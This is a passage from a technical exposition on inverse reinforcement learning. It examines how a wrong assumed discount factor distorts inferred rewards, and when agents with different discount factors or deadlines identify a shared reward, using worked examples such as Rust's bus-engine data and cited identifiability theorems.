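Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when an inferred reward is guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one. The analyst assumes a behavioural model, which is a rule that turns each reward into a policy. The model is misspecified if the agent follows a different rule. Theorem 3.7 covers models whose policy stays the same under potential shaping with the model's own discount factor. If the analyst and the agent both use models of this kind but with different discount factors, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to have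 the right optimal policies. The theorem holds in every environment except those in which the agent's actions never affect its next state.

This covers the soft-optimal agent, the perfect optimiser, and a third common model, the Boltzmann-rational agent. A Boltzmann-rational agent differs from a soft-optimal one only in computing each action's value as if it would act perfectly from then on.

A wrong noise level is far less serious. Skalse and Abate show that, for the two noisy models, an analyst who assumes the wrong noise level still infers a reward that ranks all policies correctly. For the soft-optimal agent, this follows from Theorem 1, because doubling λ and v together doubles the whole reward, which doesn't change which plans are better. An analyst can't compensate for a wrong γ by rescaling the reward.

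The theorem shows that the inferred reward could be wrong, not that it will be. Its standard is also strict, since a reward counts as wrong if its optimal policies differ at all from those of the true reward. Skalse and Abate write that the optimal policies will "presumably" be similar if the two discount factors are close, but they leave the question for later work.

### How large the error can be

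In a second paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that the presumption is false in the worst case. They measure how far apart two rewards are, for which the ordinary Euclidean distance between their values is a poor guide. A reward can be very far from its double, although both rank all policies in the same way. A tiny reward is very close to its negative, which ranks policies in the opposite order.

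Their measure, the STARC distance, removes the differences that don't affect the ranking before it compares anything. It has three steps:

1. For each reward, take all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping, and choose the one with the smallest Euclidean length. (Their rewards can also depend on the next state, so this step also allows moving reward between possible next states if the expected reward of each action stays the same.)
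2. Divide the result by its length, so that scale no longer matters. If the length is zero, leave it as it is.
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

The distance ranges from 0, if the two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, if they rank them in opposite ways. A small distance limits the loss from optimising one reward in place of the other. In the three rooms, the reward that an analyst would infer with γ' = 0.45 is about 0.13 from the true one. This is small even though the inferred reward for the corridor has the wrong sign, because the distance compares rankings only in the building as it stands.

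Theorem 4 of the 2024 paper shows that if the assumed and true discount factors differ, however slightly, the analyst can't guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5. The result again requires that the model be insensitive to potential shaping under its own discount factor, and that actions sometimes affect the next state. It holds whichever discount factor we use to compare the rewards.

Skalse and Abate describe two rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but under their formula that distance corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart. An easier comparison is with a constant reward, which ranks all policies equally. A constant reward has length zero after the first step of the formula, so it is exactly 0.5 away from every reward that isn't indifferent between policies. In the worst case, then, an analyst with a slightly wrong γ has no better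 guarantee than one who ignores the data and reports that the agent is indifferent between all policies.

Suppose the agent's discount factor differs from the one we use to compare rewards. If a reward consists only of a shaping term for the agent's discount factor, the agent behaves the same under that reward and its negative. Under the comparison discount factor, the term doesn't cancel, so the two rewards rank policies in opposite ways and are a distance of 1 apart. The analyst sees the same behaviour and infers the same reward in both cases, and that reward must be at least 0.5 from one of the two, which gives the threshold. If the agent's discount factor is instead the one we use for the comparison, the analyst's must differ from it. The analyst's model then predicts the same behaviour for a shaping term for the analyst's discount factor and for its negative, so the set of rewards that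 fit can include exact opposites.

### Why closeness does not help

Skalse and Abate illustrate the mechanism with three states. An agent starts in state 0 and has to get to state 2, either directly or by a detour through state 1. Take any reward, add γ'x to the step from state 0 to state 1, and subtract x from the step from state 1 to state 2. An agent with discount factor γ' gains γ'x at once and loses x one step later, which it values at γ'x, so the change makes no difference to it. An agent with discount factor γ values the later loss at γx, so for this agent the detour changes in value by

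γ'x − γx = (γ' − γ)x

Suppose the agent's γ is 0.91, the analyst assumes 0.90, and the detour is really 5 units better than the direct route. With x = 1,000, the analyst's reward adds 900 for entering state 1 and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it. Under the assumed 0.90, these cancel. Under the true 0.91, the 1,000 is discounted to 910, which leaves a net penalty of 10 units and makes the detour look 5 units worse than the direct route. If the discount factors differed by only 0.0001, x = 100,000 would leave the same penalty. However small the difference is, a large enough shaping term can reverse which route looks better.

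This is very different from the smooth error in the three rooms. There, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor made the analyst add about 1 per cent of V to the reward, and because rewards could depend only on the state, the analyst could add nothing else. In the detour example, the reward for a step depends on where the agent goes, and x can be as large as we like.

An analyst is unlikely to choose rewards of 900 and −1,000 to explain a choice worth 5 units. Many methods are designed to favour small or simple rewards and would not select these. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case analysis, and that restricting the set of possible rewards may remove the bad cases, provided that the set still contains the true reward. In an extreme example from their 2023 paper, the analyst knows that only one transition carries a reward. The discount factor then no longer affects which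 policies are optimal, and the theorem about optimal policies no longer applies.

So the worst-case theorem doesn't mean that everyone who assumes 0.95 for an agent with 0.96 gets a useless answer. It means that the data and the model alone don't prevent one, and that any protection has to come from the restriction, or from whatever rule the method uses to choose among rewards that fit equally well. Analysts seldom examine that rule as closely as they examine the fit. (Skalse and Abate leave open whether a similar theorem holds for agents that discount hyperbolically.)

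### When a small modelling error gives a small reward error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They consider an analyst who describes the reward by a list of parameters and chooses the parameters that make the observed actions most likely. Their Theorem 3 bounds the resulting error:

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the true and assumed policies

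The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. Hong and colleagues compute it at the true reward and average it over the states the agent visits. A better model of the agent therefore gives a tighter bound on the error in the inferred reward. They list a wrong discount factor among the modelling errors the theorem covers.

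The theorem assumes that a single set of parameters fits the data best. It also assumes strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, if raising a parameter makes an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues think this condition is natural for many kinds of behaviour, but they also give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

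We can check the bound on the household robot with two rooms. The robot has a discount factor of 0.9, a reward gap of 1.11 between the rooms, and log-odds of 1 for staying in the better one. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.5 infers a gap of 2. The gap is the only parameter, and the curvature of the log-probabilities is γ²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of staying and γ is the discount factor in the analyst's model. For gaps between 0 and 2, the smallest curvature is 0.049. At the true gap, the divergence between the policies for the two discount factors is 0.021, so the bound on the squared error is 2/0.049 × 0.021, or about 0.84. The actual squared error is 0.79.

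The same calculation shows that the bound stops being useful when γ' is small. The curvature of the analyst's model is at most γ'²/4, so the factor 2/c is at least 8/γ'². This minimum is about 10 for γ' = 0.9 and 800 for γ' = 0.1. This matches the error formula, in which the multiplier also grows without limit as γ' approaches 0.

The result's assumptions rule out the rewards that make Skalse and Abate's theorem true, so the two don't contradict each other. If the analyst allows every reward, adding a shaping term leaves the probability of every action unchanged. The log-probabilities are then flat in that direction, so they can't curve downwards by any positive c, and no single reward fits best. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that uniqueness is a strong assumption, but they make it because they regard identifiability as a separate question from sensitivity to modelling errors.

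Skalse and Abate object that the assumption of a unique reward fails in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when to expect strong log-concavity. They also object to measuring the error by Euclidean distance, for the same reasons that led them to the STARC distance. Hong and colleagues compare the rewards directly because the analyst usually doesn't know where someone will use the reward, and some environment can always turn a small disagreement between rewards into a large loss. They accept that a better measure of similarity might improve the result.

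Hong and colleagues also prove a worst-case result. Their Theorem 2 concerns agents with a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any dataset, they construct an agent that is as close as we like to the model in every state, but for which the squared error exceeds half its largest possible value. The construction changes the agent's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset, so they consider it unlikely in practice. Their experiments support this. In small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward, and they found the same with demonstrations by real people.

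### Bus engines

Real data show how much the assumption can matter. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who was superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, for each bus, Zurcher either kept the engine or replaced it. In Rust's model, a replacement has a fixed cost, and the monthly cost of running an engine rises in a straight line with its mileage. Rust estimated both costs twice, once with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999 and once with 0, which describes a manager who thinks only about the current month. For one group of buses he obtained these estimates, in units that correspond to λ = 1:

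| | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of replacing an engine | 10.1 | 7.6 |
| Increase in monthly running cost per 5,000 miles | 0.0023 | 0.0715 |
| Log-likelihood | −3304.2 | −3306.0 |

The two models give very different cost estimates for the same man. With γ = 0, the estimated running cost rises about 31 times as fast with mileage as it does in the other model.

The reason is the one that made the corridor look attractive, with costs in place of rewards. The log-odds of replacing an engine are

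extra running cost of the old engine − cost of replacement + γ × [expected V with a new engine − expected V with the old one]

If γ is 0, the last term vanishes and only this month's running cost can account for the rise in replacement with mileage. At 200,000 miles, the extra running cost is 40 × 0.0715, or 2.9, and the log-odds of replacement are about −4.8, a chance of a little under 1 per cent a month. With γ = 0.9999, the extra running cost is only 0.09, so for the same chance of replacement, the better prospects of a new engine must contribute about 5.2 to the log-odds. A high-mileage engine costs the patient manager little this month but means many costly months ahead, and the myopic model puts all of that cost into the current month.

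The replacement cost changes much less, from 10.1 to 7.6. Replacing a brand-new engine brings no benefit now or later, so in both models the log-odds of doing so equal minus the replacement cost. The monthly chance is about one in 24,000 with the estimate of 10.1 and one in 2,000 with the estimate of 7.6. Telling these apart would take a very long record of nearly new engines.

The models fit almost equally well, even though their estimated costs are so different. The log-likelihoods differ by 1.9, and if Zurcher were myopic, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 5 per cent of the time. When Rust pooled this group with three others, the gap grew to 6.4, which is stronger evidence against myopia. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, repeated Rust's 12 estimates and six tests of myopia after resolving discrepancies in the data processing. The estimates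 and log-likelihoods changed modestly, and the test results stayed essentially the same.

Even this evidence depends on Rust's assumption that running costs rise linearly with mileage. If he had let the running cost take any value at each mileage, both discount factors would have fitted equally well. The small difference in fit is therefore evidence about Zurcher's patience only if his running costs really did rise linearly.

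The choice matters to anyone who wants to predict his behaviour under new conditions. Suppose the price of an engine doubles, and ignore the random shocks for simplicity. A myopic manager replaces an engine when its extra running cost in one month exceeds the cost of a new one. With running costs that rise in a straight line, he would now wait until twice the mileage, and so buy half as many engines. A very patient manager minimises the average cost per month. If R is the replacement cost, and the monthly running cost rises by k for every month the engine is in use, then replacing it every T months costs on average

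R/T + kT/2

This is lowest when T is the square root of 2R/k. Doubling R therefore lengthens the interval by only 41 per cent, and purchases fall by 29 per cent instead of 50.

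## Can agents with different known discount factors reveal the reward they share?

An analyst can't separate immediate reward from future prospects using a single agent's choices, however long the record. A second agent with the same reward but a different discount factor weights the future differently, so an analyst who knows both discount factors can work out both parts by comparing the two agents.

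Take two householders who both have u = 6.9 and c = 2. One has γ = 0.9 and books a service in 75 per cent of years, so her log-odds are 1.1. The other has γ = 0.5 and books in 43 per cent of years, so hers are −0.28. An analyst who knows the discount factors but not u or c can write

0.45 u − c = 1.1

0.25 u − c = −0.28

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.2u = 1.38, so u = 6.9, and either equation then gives c = 2. Each householder's equation alone allows a line of possible pairs of u and c. The two lines have different slopes, so they cross at a single point.

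This example is unusually simple because, whatever the discount factor, starting a year with a reliable boiler is worth u more than starting with a faulty one. In most problems a patient agent and an impatient one value the same state differently, so the analyst has to find two unknown value functions. Theorem 2 of Cao and colleagues shows when this is possible.

### Subtracting one agent from the other

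Suppose the agents have discount factors γ and γ', policies π and π', and value functions v and w. Since they share the reward r, Theorem 1 gives two formulas for it:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × [expected v after a]

r(s,a) = log π'(a|s) + w(s) − γ' × [expected w after a]

Subtracting one from the other removes the reward:

log π(a|s) − log π'(a|s) = w(s) − v(s) + [expected value of γv − γ'w after a]

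The analyst can measure the left side, and the right side contains the unknown values multiplied only by known numbers. With n states and k actions, this gives nk linear equations in 2n unknowns.

The system never has exactly one solution, because adding a constant to the reward shifts both value functions without changing behaviour. Any two solutions differ by a solution of the same equations with zero on the left. Those equations also hold when a single reward fits one policy under two discount factors. Under the rank condition, only constant functions solve them, so the data determine v up to a constant, and Theorem 1 then gives the reward up to a constant.

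The theorem also allows for the case in which no shared reward exists. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 50 equations in 20 unknowns. One unknown is always free, so the two policies must satisfy 31 conditions for a shared reward to exist. If they don't, the agents can't share a reward, or the model is wrong in some other way.

### A test for identification

Cao and colleagues state their condition in a form that is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and others give an equivalent test in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action a, take its transition matrix T_a and the identity matrix I, place the blocks I − γT_a and I − γ'T_a side by side, and stack the results for all actions. This matrix has 2n columns. The behaviour of the two agents identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if its rank is 2n − 1. (The test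 also covers agents in different environments, in which case each block uses the transition matrix of its own agent.)

The test is simpler when the agents differ only in their discount factors. By Corollary 5 of Rolland and colleagues, the analyst can fix one action b, stack the differences T_a − T_b for all the other actions, and check that the resulting matrix has rank n − 1. This matrix form of the rank condition doesn't contain γ or γ', so with perfect data any two different discount factors will do.

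The same condition decides whether one agent's behaviour identifies a state-only reward. To see why, take the subtracted equation for action a and subtract the one for action b in the same state. The terms v(s) and w(s) drop out. Writing h for γv − γ'w, we get

[first agent's log-odds of a over b] − [second agent's log-odds of a over b] = [expected h after a] − [expected h after b]

A single agent with a state-only reward obeys the same equation, with only its own log-odds on the left and γv in place of h. The reward cancels here because it is the same for both actions, whereas with two agents it cancels because they share it. In both cases, the analyst must recover a function of the next state knowing only how its expected value differs between actions. The rank condition guarantees that these differences determine the function up to a constant.

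Once the analyst has h, the subtracted equation gives v − w in every state. If we call this difference d, then

v = (h − γ'd) / (γ − γ')

and Theorem 1 gives the reward.

These results all depend on agents making noisy choices. Rolland and colleagues show that the test stays the same if we replace the entropy bonus with any other strongly convex function of the policy, but the recovered reward changes, so the analyst still has to know the form of the noise. The test doesn't apply to agents that always choose the best action, or that always do apart from occasional random slips. For optimal agents, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* changes the environment instead of the discount factor, and recovers a state-only reward up to scale and a constant.

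### Two robots in two rooms

Two robots are in separate copies of the two-room house and share a reward, which may now depend on the action as well as the room. The analyst so has to find four reward values, one for each action in each room. The first robot has γ = 0 and chooses to stay half the time, whichever room it is in. The second has γ = 0.5, and its log-odds of staying are +1 in room 1 and −1 in room 2.

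The first robot ignores the future, so its even choices show that staying and moving bring the same immediate reward in each room. The second robot's preference for room 1 must then come entirely from the future. Its log-odds of staying in room 1 are 0.5 × [v(1) − v(2)] = 1, so the value gap between the rooms is 2. Setting v(2) to 0 and using Theorem 1 for the second robot gives all four rewards:

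room 1, stay: −0.31 + 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.69

room 1, move: −1.31 + 2 − 0 = 0.69

room 2, stay: −1.31 + 0 − 0 = −1.31

room 2, move: −0.31 + 0 − 0.5 × 2 = −1.31

The reward gap between the rooms is 2, and the reward doesn't depend on the action. An analyst who saw only the second robot would have had to assume that the action makes no difference to the reward, because the robot could also have behaved this way if it liked staying in room 1 and moving out of room 2.

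That other explanation would have been right if the first robot had behaved exactly like the second. The shared reward would then be log π plus a constant, because only rewards of that form fit the same policy under both discount factors in this example.

The two robots might also have no reward in common. Suppose the first robot still chooses evenly, but the second has log-odds of +1 for staying in each room. A shared reward would then have to make room 1 worth 2 more than room 2 to the second robot, to explain its choices in room 1, and 2 less, to explain its choices in room 2, which is impossible.

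### Simulations

Cao and colleagues tried this on a randomly generated problem with 10 states and 5 actions. They took the exact policy of an agent with γ = 0.95 and ran an optimisation algorithm from six random starting points to find a reward and a value function that would reproduce it. The algorithm matched the policy to within about 0.0001, but it found the wrong rewards. Since it already had the exact policy, more data would not have helped.

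Cao and colleagues then added the policy of an agent with the same reward and γ = 0.25. From the same starting points, the algorithm now consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant. The reward errors were about a tenth of their previous size, and Cao and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the optimiser. The algorithm recovered the reward more accurately even though it matched the two policies slightly less closely than it had matched the single one, with policy errors of the order of 0.001.

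Rolland and colleagues point out that Cao and colleagues never checked whether their example met the condition of their own theorem. Rolland and colleagues calculated the rank first in their experiments. In 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, the 2n − 1 that the test requires. They also used a grid of 100 squares in which an agent can move up, down, left or right, but sometimes lands on a random neighbouring square. The reward depended on the square and included a penalty of 30 for moving right, 20 for moving down and 10 for moving left. They recovered it up to a constant from two agents that differed only in γ, and also recovered it from two agents with γ = 0.9 that landed on a random neighbouring square with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4. When they removed the penalties, the method found a state-only reward even though they hadn't restricted it to such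 rewards.

These experiments confirm the algebra, but they all start from exact policies, so they don't show how errors in real behavioural data would affect the method.

### Quadratic rewards

Two discount factors always suffice in one well-known class of problems. For example, suppose a person adjusts the heating in a room. The state s is the temperature relative to some reference point, the action a is the adjustment, and the next temperature is s + a plus random noise. The reward is a quadratic function of s and a. It might, for instance, fall with the square of the distance from a comfortable temperature and the square of the adjustment. If the person is soft-optimal, their action follows a normal distribution whose mean depends linearly on the temperature.

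Cao and colleagues show that one agent's policy leaves two numbers in the reward free, besides the constant. One of them comes from adding βs² to the value function, for any number β. By Theorem 1, this changes the reward by

βs² − γβ(s + a)² = β × [(1 − γ)s² − 2γsa − γa²]

plus a constant from the noise. If we treat the coefficients of s², sa and a² as a point in three-dimensional space, the policy of one agent confines this point to a line. For γ = 0.9 the line runs in the direction (0.1, −1.8, −0.9), and for γ = 0.5 it runs in the direction (0.5, −1, −0.5). These aren't multiples of each other, so the lines aren't parallel and can meet in only one point. The same argument, with lines in a plane, gives the coefficients of s and a.

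Changing γ always turns these lines, so for agents with the same dynamics any two discount factors identify the reward up to a constant. No separate rank condition is needed, because the expected next value of a non-constant quadratic function always depends on the adjustment. (This does assume that the adjustment affects the average next temperature. If the radiator is broken, two discount factors are no better than one.)

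### Discount factors that are close together

The size of the gap between the discount factors greatly affects accuracy in practice, even though it does not affect whether the agents identify the reward in theory. The formula for v divides by γ − γ', which magnifies any error in the estimated policies. In the boiler example, the analyst computes u by dividing the difference between the two householders' log-odds by 0.5(γ − γ').

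The table shows how much data the analyst needs to estimate u with a standard error of 0.5. One householder has γ = 0.9, and the other has the discount factor in the first column. Both have u = 6.9 and c = 2.

| Second householder's γ | How often she books | Years of records needed for each γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 290 |
| 0.5 | 43% | 940 |
| 0.8 | 68% | 16,000 |
| 0.89 | 74% | 1.7 million |

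An analyst could get 940 years of records by following 94 similar householders for ten years, but 1.7 million is out of reach.

For larger problems, Cao and colleagues recommend looking at the singular values of the linear system, which measure how strongly it stretches or shrinks different combinations of the unknowns. The smallest is always zero because of the free constant, so the relevant measure is the ratio of the largest to the second smallest. When this ratio is high, small errors in the data can cause large errors in the answer. In the two-room house, the ratio is 4.3 for discount factors of 0 and 0.5, and 360 for 0.89 and 0.9.

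Errors in the transition probabilities cause a further problem, because they can make the rank test pass when it should fail. Suppose that services don't affect the weather but that, by chance, the days after a service in the record were slightly sunnier than usual. The estimated matrices would then suggest that services bring sunshine. Rolland and colleagues give a safeguard in their Theorem 8. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, the analyst can trust a pass as long as the second-smallest singular value exceeds

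ε × √(2k) × the larger discount factor

In the two-room house, this allows an ε of up to 0.48 when the two discount factors are 0 and 0.5, but only 0.004 when they are 0.89 and 0.9. Halving ε takes about four times as much data.

### What more agents can and cannot add

If a variable depends only on its own past and no action affects it, the analyst can't fully identify the reward from any number of agents. Rolland and colleagues prove this in their Corollary 6. Suppose the state includes the weather, and we add 5 to the householder's reward on every sunny day. Whatever her discount factor, this raises the value of all her plans by the same amount, because none of them brings more sunshine. The analyst therefore can't learn how much householders like sunshine from their decisions about servicing their boilers, even by comparing patient householders with impatient ones.

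This is harmless for many purposes, because a preference that can't affect any choice can't make a prediction of behaviour wrong. But the preference would matter to someone deciding whether to move the householder to a sunnier town.

Rolland and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the grid that has wind, which changes direction randomly at every step and pushes the agent one extra square. Observing agents in places with different winds narrowed down the reward until there were four agents, and further agents added nothing. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that this number is linked to the number of wind directions, which is also four. This is to be expected, because an agent might like a particular square in a north wind and dislike it in a south wind. If the two cancel out on average, they can't affect its decision to go there, because it can't choose the wind it will find. They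 don't cancel out for an agent in a place where the north wind is more common. With four sufficiently different wind patterns, no such preference can stay hidden, except a liking for the wind itself. The reward recovered from four agents was still not the true one, but it led to the right policy under a new wind pattern.

Rolland and colleagues' other example is a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity rises and falls for reasons outside its control. The model has 400 states, so identification requires a rank of 799, but two firms facing different amounts of volatility gave a rank of only 552. Knowing the form of the reward can make up for this. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of the firm's output, remaining capital and investment, they recovered all three weights exactly.

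When the rank condition fails for some other reason, a third discount factor may help. Rolland and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions in which the behaviour of two agents with different discount factors doesn't identify the reward. The ranks they report imply that adding a third agent with another discount factor would identify it up to a constant.

Observing the third agent would add nothing if the environment has an action that commutes with every other. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward that fits two agents then correctly predicts the behaviour of an agent with any third discount factor. Two actions commute if taking them in either order gives the agent the same chances of ending up in each state. On a grid without edges, for example, going up and then right leads to the same square as going right and then up. Edges break this rule, but the predictions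 were still correct in the windy grid, so the condition is stricter than necessary.

### Do the agents want the same things?

The method assumes that the agents share a reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) also studies experts who share a reward but have their own discount factors, and contrasts this with work in which each expert pursues a different task. A programmer can give artificial agents the same reward, but people who differ in patience may well differ in other ways too. For example, an impatient householder may be younger, poorer, or less bothered by having a plumber in the house.

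A modest difference of this kind can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the householder with γ = 0.9 still has u = 6.9 and c = 2, but the one with γ = 0.5 has c = 1. The second now books in 67 per cent of years instead of 43. An analyst who assumes that they share a reward finds u = 1.9 and c = −0.25, and concludes that both mind a faulty boiler very little and like having it serviced. This reward fits both records perfectly. If the householders share a reward, their log-odds of booking must change by the same amount between a reliable and a faulty year. They meet this condition because neither householder's log-odds change at all. Checking the conditions can therefore reveal some false assumptions of a shared reward, but not all.

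The analyst can miss a mistake about the discount factors in the same way. If the second householder does have c = 2 but her γ is 0.7 instead of 0.5, the analyst finds u = 3.45, half the true value, and the fit is again perfect.

Observing one person under two discount factors would be safer. Rolland and colleagues suggest a similar approach for environments, following a single expert while the surroundings change. A change in the householder's prospects could change her γ. If she is both impatient and unsure of staying, a guaranteed long lease would raise γ from about 0.90 to 0.95 and need not change her tastes. But these values are so close that the analyst would need about 80,000 years of records on each side of the change to estimate u with a standard error of 0.5. A lease that ends on a known date works much better.

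### Deadlines

Suppose a tenant with γ = 0.9, u = 6.9 and c = 2 knows that this is her last year in the house. A service improves the boiler's chances only next year, when she will be gone, so her log-odds of booking are −c. She books 12 per cent of the time, like a householder with γ = 0. In every earlier year her log-odds are 0.5γu − c, and she books 75 per cent of the time. An analyst who knows γ can work out c from the last year and then u from the earlier ones. The comparison involves one person with one reward, and the approaching deadline changes how much of the future counts.

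*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies deadlines in deterministic environments, where the current state and action fully determine the next state. In these environments, a soft-optimal agent follows each possible path with probability proportional to the exponential of the path's total discounted reward. The analyst can therefore use the frequencies of two paths with the same starting point to calculate the difference between their totals. Each total is a discounted sum of single-step rewards, so the analyst again has a system of linear equations. If the paths are varied enough, these equations give the reward of every action in every state, up to a constant.

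Path frequencies don't always reveal total rewards when outcomes are random. Kim and colleagues give the example of an environment in which the next state is completely random whatever the agent does. There, a soft-optimal agent will choose its actions at random, even if one state is worth 10 more than all the others.

Theorem 4 of Cao and colleagues extends the result to random outcomes. It assumes that the reward stays the same over time and that the analyst knows γ, the deadline and the value of ending in each state. It also requires that there is some step at which the agent could be in any of the states, and that different sequences of actions lead to sufficiently different expected visits to the states, with later visits discounted.

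Cao and colleagues show that in a deterministic environment, a deadline of d + 1 steps is long enough if the agent can stay in its starting state and can reach every other state within d steps. In the two-room house, d is 1, so two steps are enough. The same rule holds with random outcomes if every state has as many independent actions as there are possible next states. The boiler example meets this condition, so the tenant's last two years are enough to identify her reward.

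The analyst needs records of many tenants, or of one tenant over many leases, because each lease has only one last year. The analyst also needs to know the value of the final state. Suppose the tenant gets a refund worth 2 to her if she leaves a reliable boiler. Her log-odds in the last year are then 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −1.1. An analyst who doesn't know about the refund would conclude that c = 1.1 and u = 4.9.

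The assumption that the reward stays the same over time is just as important. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that can change at every step. Each step then has its own free value function, so the deadline no longer helps identify the reward. For example, a tenant might have u = 0 throughout, with c = −1.1 until her last year because she enjoys the plumber's visits, and c = 2 in her last year because packing makes them a nuisance. She would book exactly as often as the tenant who dislikes cold showers.

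Shehab and colleagues propose choosing the reward that changes as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline and keeps the same reward for as long as it can explain the behaviour, then switches to a new one. They prove that this minimises the number of changes. For the tenant it would choose the reward with u = 6.9 and c = 2, which never changes. This is the simpler explanation, but her bookings alone can't show that it is the true one.

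## Can the reward and several unknown discount factors be learned together?

The behaviour of two agents with different discount factors can reveal the reward they share, but only if the analyst knows both discount factors. An analyst who knows neither must infer both along with the reward, and the behaviour of the two agents may not be enough to do this.

Suppose two soft-optimal robots in the house with two rooms share a state-only reward. Each robot's log-odds of staying in room 1 are γ × [r(1) − r(2)]. If these are 1 for the first robot and 0.5 for the second, the first robot's discount factor must be twice the second's. But discount factors of 0.9 and 0.45 fit with a reward gap of 1.11, and so do 0.5 and 0.25 with a gap of 2, or 0.1 and 0.05 with a gap of 10. The robots' behaviour determines the ratio of their discount factors but not their levels, and a third robot would only add another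 ratio.

### When more states help

The levels can come out in a larger environment. We keep the state-only reward and assume the rank condition. By Theorem 5 of Cao and colleagues, an agent's choices then determine the product γV in every state, up to a constant. Call this product p. If m(s) is the softened maximum of expected p over the agent's actions, then

r(s) = p(s)/γ − m(s)

up to a constant. The analyst can calculate both p and m from the record, so γ is the only unknown on the right. Two agents with the same reward must give the same answer, so in every state

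p₁(s)/γ₁ − p₂(s)/γ₂ + constant = m₁(s) − m₂(s)

This is one linear equation per state, and the unknowns are 1/γ₁, 1/γ₂ and the constant. If the equations have a solution, it is the only one exactly when p₁, p₂ and the constant function are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the other two. That takes at least three states. (This count follows from Cao and colleagues' equations. It assumes that the analyst has the exact policies and that the agents really do share a reward.)

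The three rooms from earlier are just enough. The first robot has γ = 0.9. Its log-odds are 2.7 for going from the idle room to the corridor instead of staying, and 7.2 for going from the corridor to the goal instead of back to the idle room. Both alternatives lead to the idle room, so if we set p₁ to 0 there, p₁ is 2.7 for the corridor and 7.2 for the goal. A second robot with the same reward and γ = 0.5 has log-odds of 0.73 and 4.

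The robot can reach the same two rooms from the goal as from the idle room, so m is the same in both. Subtracting the idle room's equation from the goal's therefore gives

7.2/γ₁ − 4/γ₂ = 0

This fixes only the ratio, at 1.8, as in the smaller house. The corridor leads somewhere else, and its equation is

2.7/γ₁ − 0.73/γ₂ = 1.54

Together they give γ₁ = 0.9 and γ₂ = 0.5. An analyst who guessed 0.45 and 0.25, which have the same ratio, would get contradictory results. The corridor would be worth 1.56 more than the idle room based on the first robot's record, but only 0.02 more based on the second's.

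More rooms don't always help. In a house with a hundred rooms, each one step from every other, m is the same everywhere. Then V differs from the reward only by a constant, p₁ is a multiple of p₂, and the analyst again learns only the ratio.

The answer can also be very sensitive to small errors in the estimated behaviour. The second robot chooses the corridor in 67.5 per cent of its visits to the idle and goal rooms. If the analyst's estimate were 69 per cent, the recovered discount factors would be 0.79 and 0.44. If it were 66 per cent, γ₁ would be slightly above 1, which is impossible. An estimate from a thousand visits has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so errors of this size would be common even if the analyst knew everything else exactly.

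### When the reward may depend on the action

Without the state-only restriction, we can learn less from two agents. Under the rank condition, their records determine V₁ − V₂ and γ₁V₁ − γ₂V₂, each up to a constant. For any two different discount factors, we can solve these equations for V₁ and V₂. So every such pair of discount factors fits the records, each pair with its own reward.

The two householders' records determine only the product (γ₁ − γ₂)u, which is 2.76. The true values are γ₁ = 0.9, γ₂ = 0.5 and u = 6.9, but γ₁ = 0.5, γ₂ = 0.9 and u = −6.9 fit equally well, with c = −2.8. Under the second set of values, both householders prefer a faulty boiler and enjoy the plumber's visits, and the first householder is less patient than the second. The analyst can't even tell which householder is more patient without assuming something about the reward, such as that people prefer a reliable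 boiler.

A third agent can settle the matter. Suppose that a different set of discount factors, γ₁', γ₂' and γ₃', also fits all three records. The records fix the differences between the agents' value functions, so if one value function changes, the other two must change by the same function f. They also fix γ₁V₁ − γ₂V₂, which means that, up to a constant,

(γ₁' − γ₂') f = (γ₁ − γ₁') V₁ − (γ₂ − γ₂') V₂

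The same equation holds for agents 1 and 3, so f is a combination of V₁ and V₂ and also of V₁ and V₃. If the three value functions and the constant function are linearly independent, which requires at least four states, f can only be a multiple of V₁. This forces γ₂' = γ₂ and γ₃' = γ₃. The two equations then give the same multiple only if γ₁' = γ₁ as well.

### Testing a set of discount factors

Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, studied this problem directly, and believe they were the first to do so. Their examples of people with a shared goal and different horizons include hospital teams that differ in how aggressively they take patients off ventilators. Their rewards are state-only, but the agent collects the reward of the state it arrives in. For a soft-optimal agent this gives

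log π(a|s) = [expected value of r + γV after a] − V(s)

If each step's reward depended on the room the robot ends up in instead of the room it starts in, V would be the same in both rooms of the two-room house. The log-odds of staying in room 1 would then equal the reward gap for every γ. The analyst could learn the reward by observing one robot, but could not learn the discount factors however many robots they observed.

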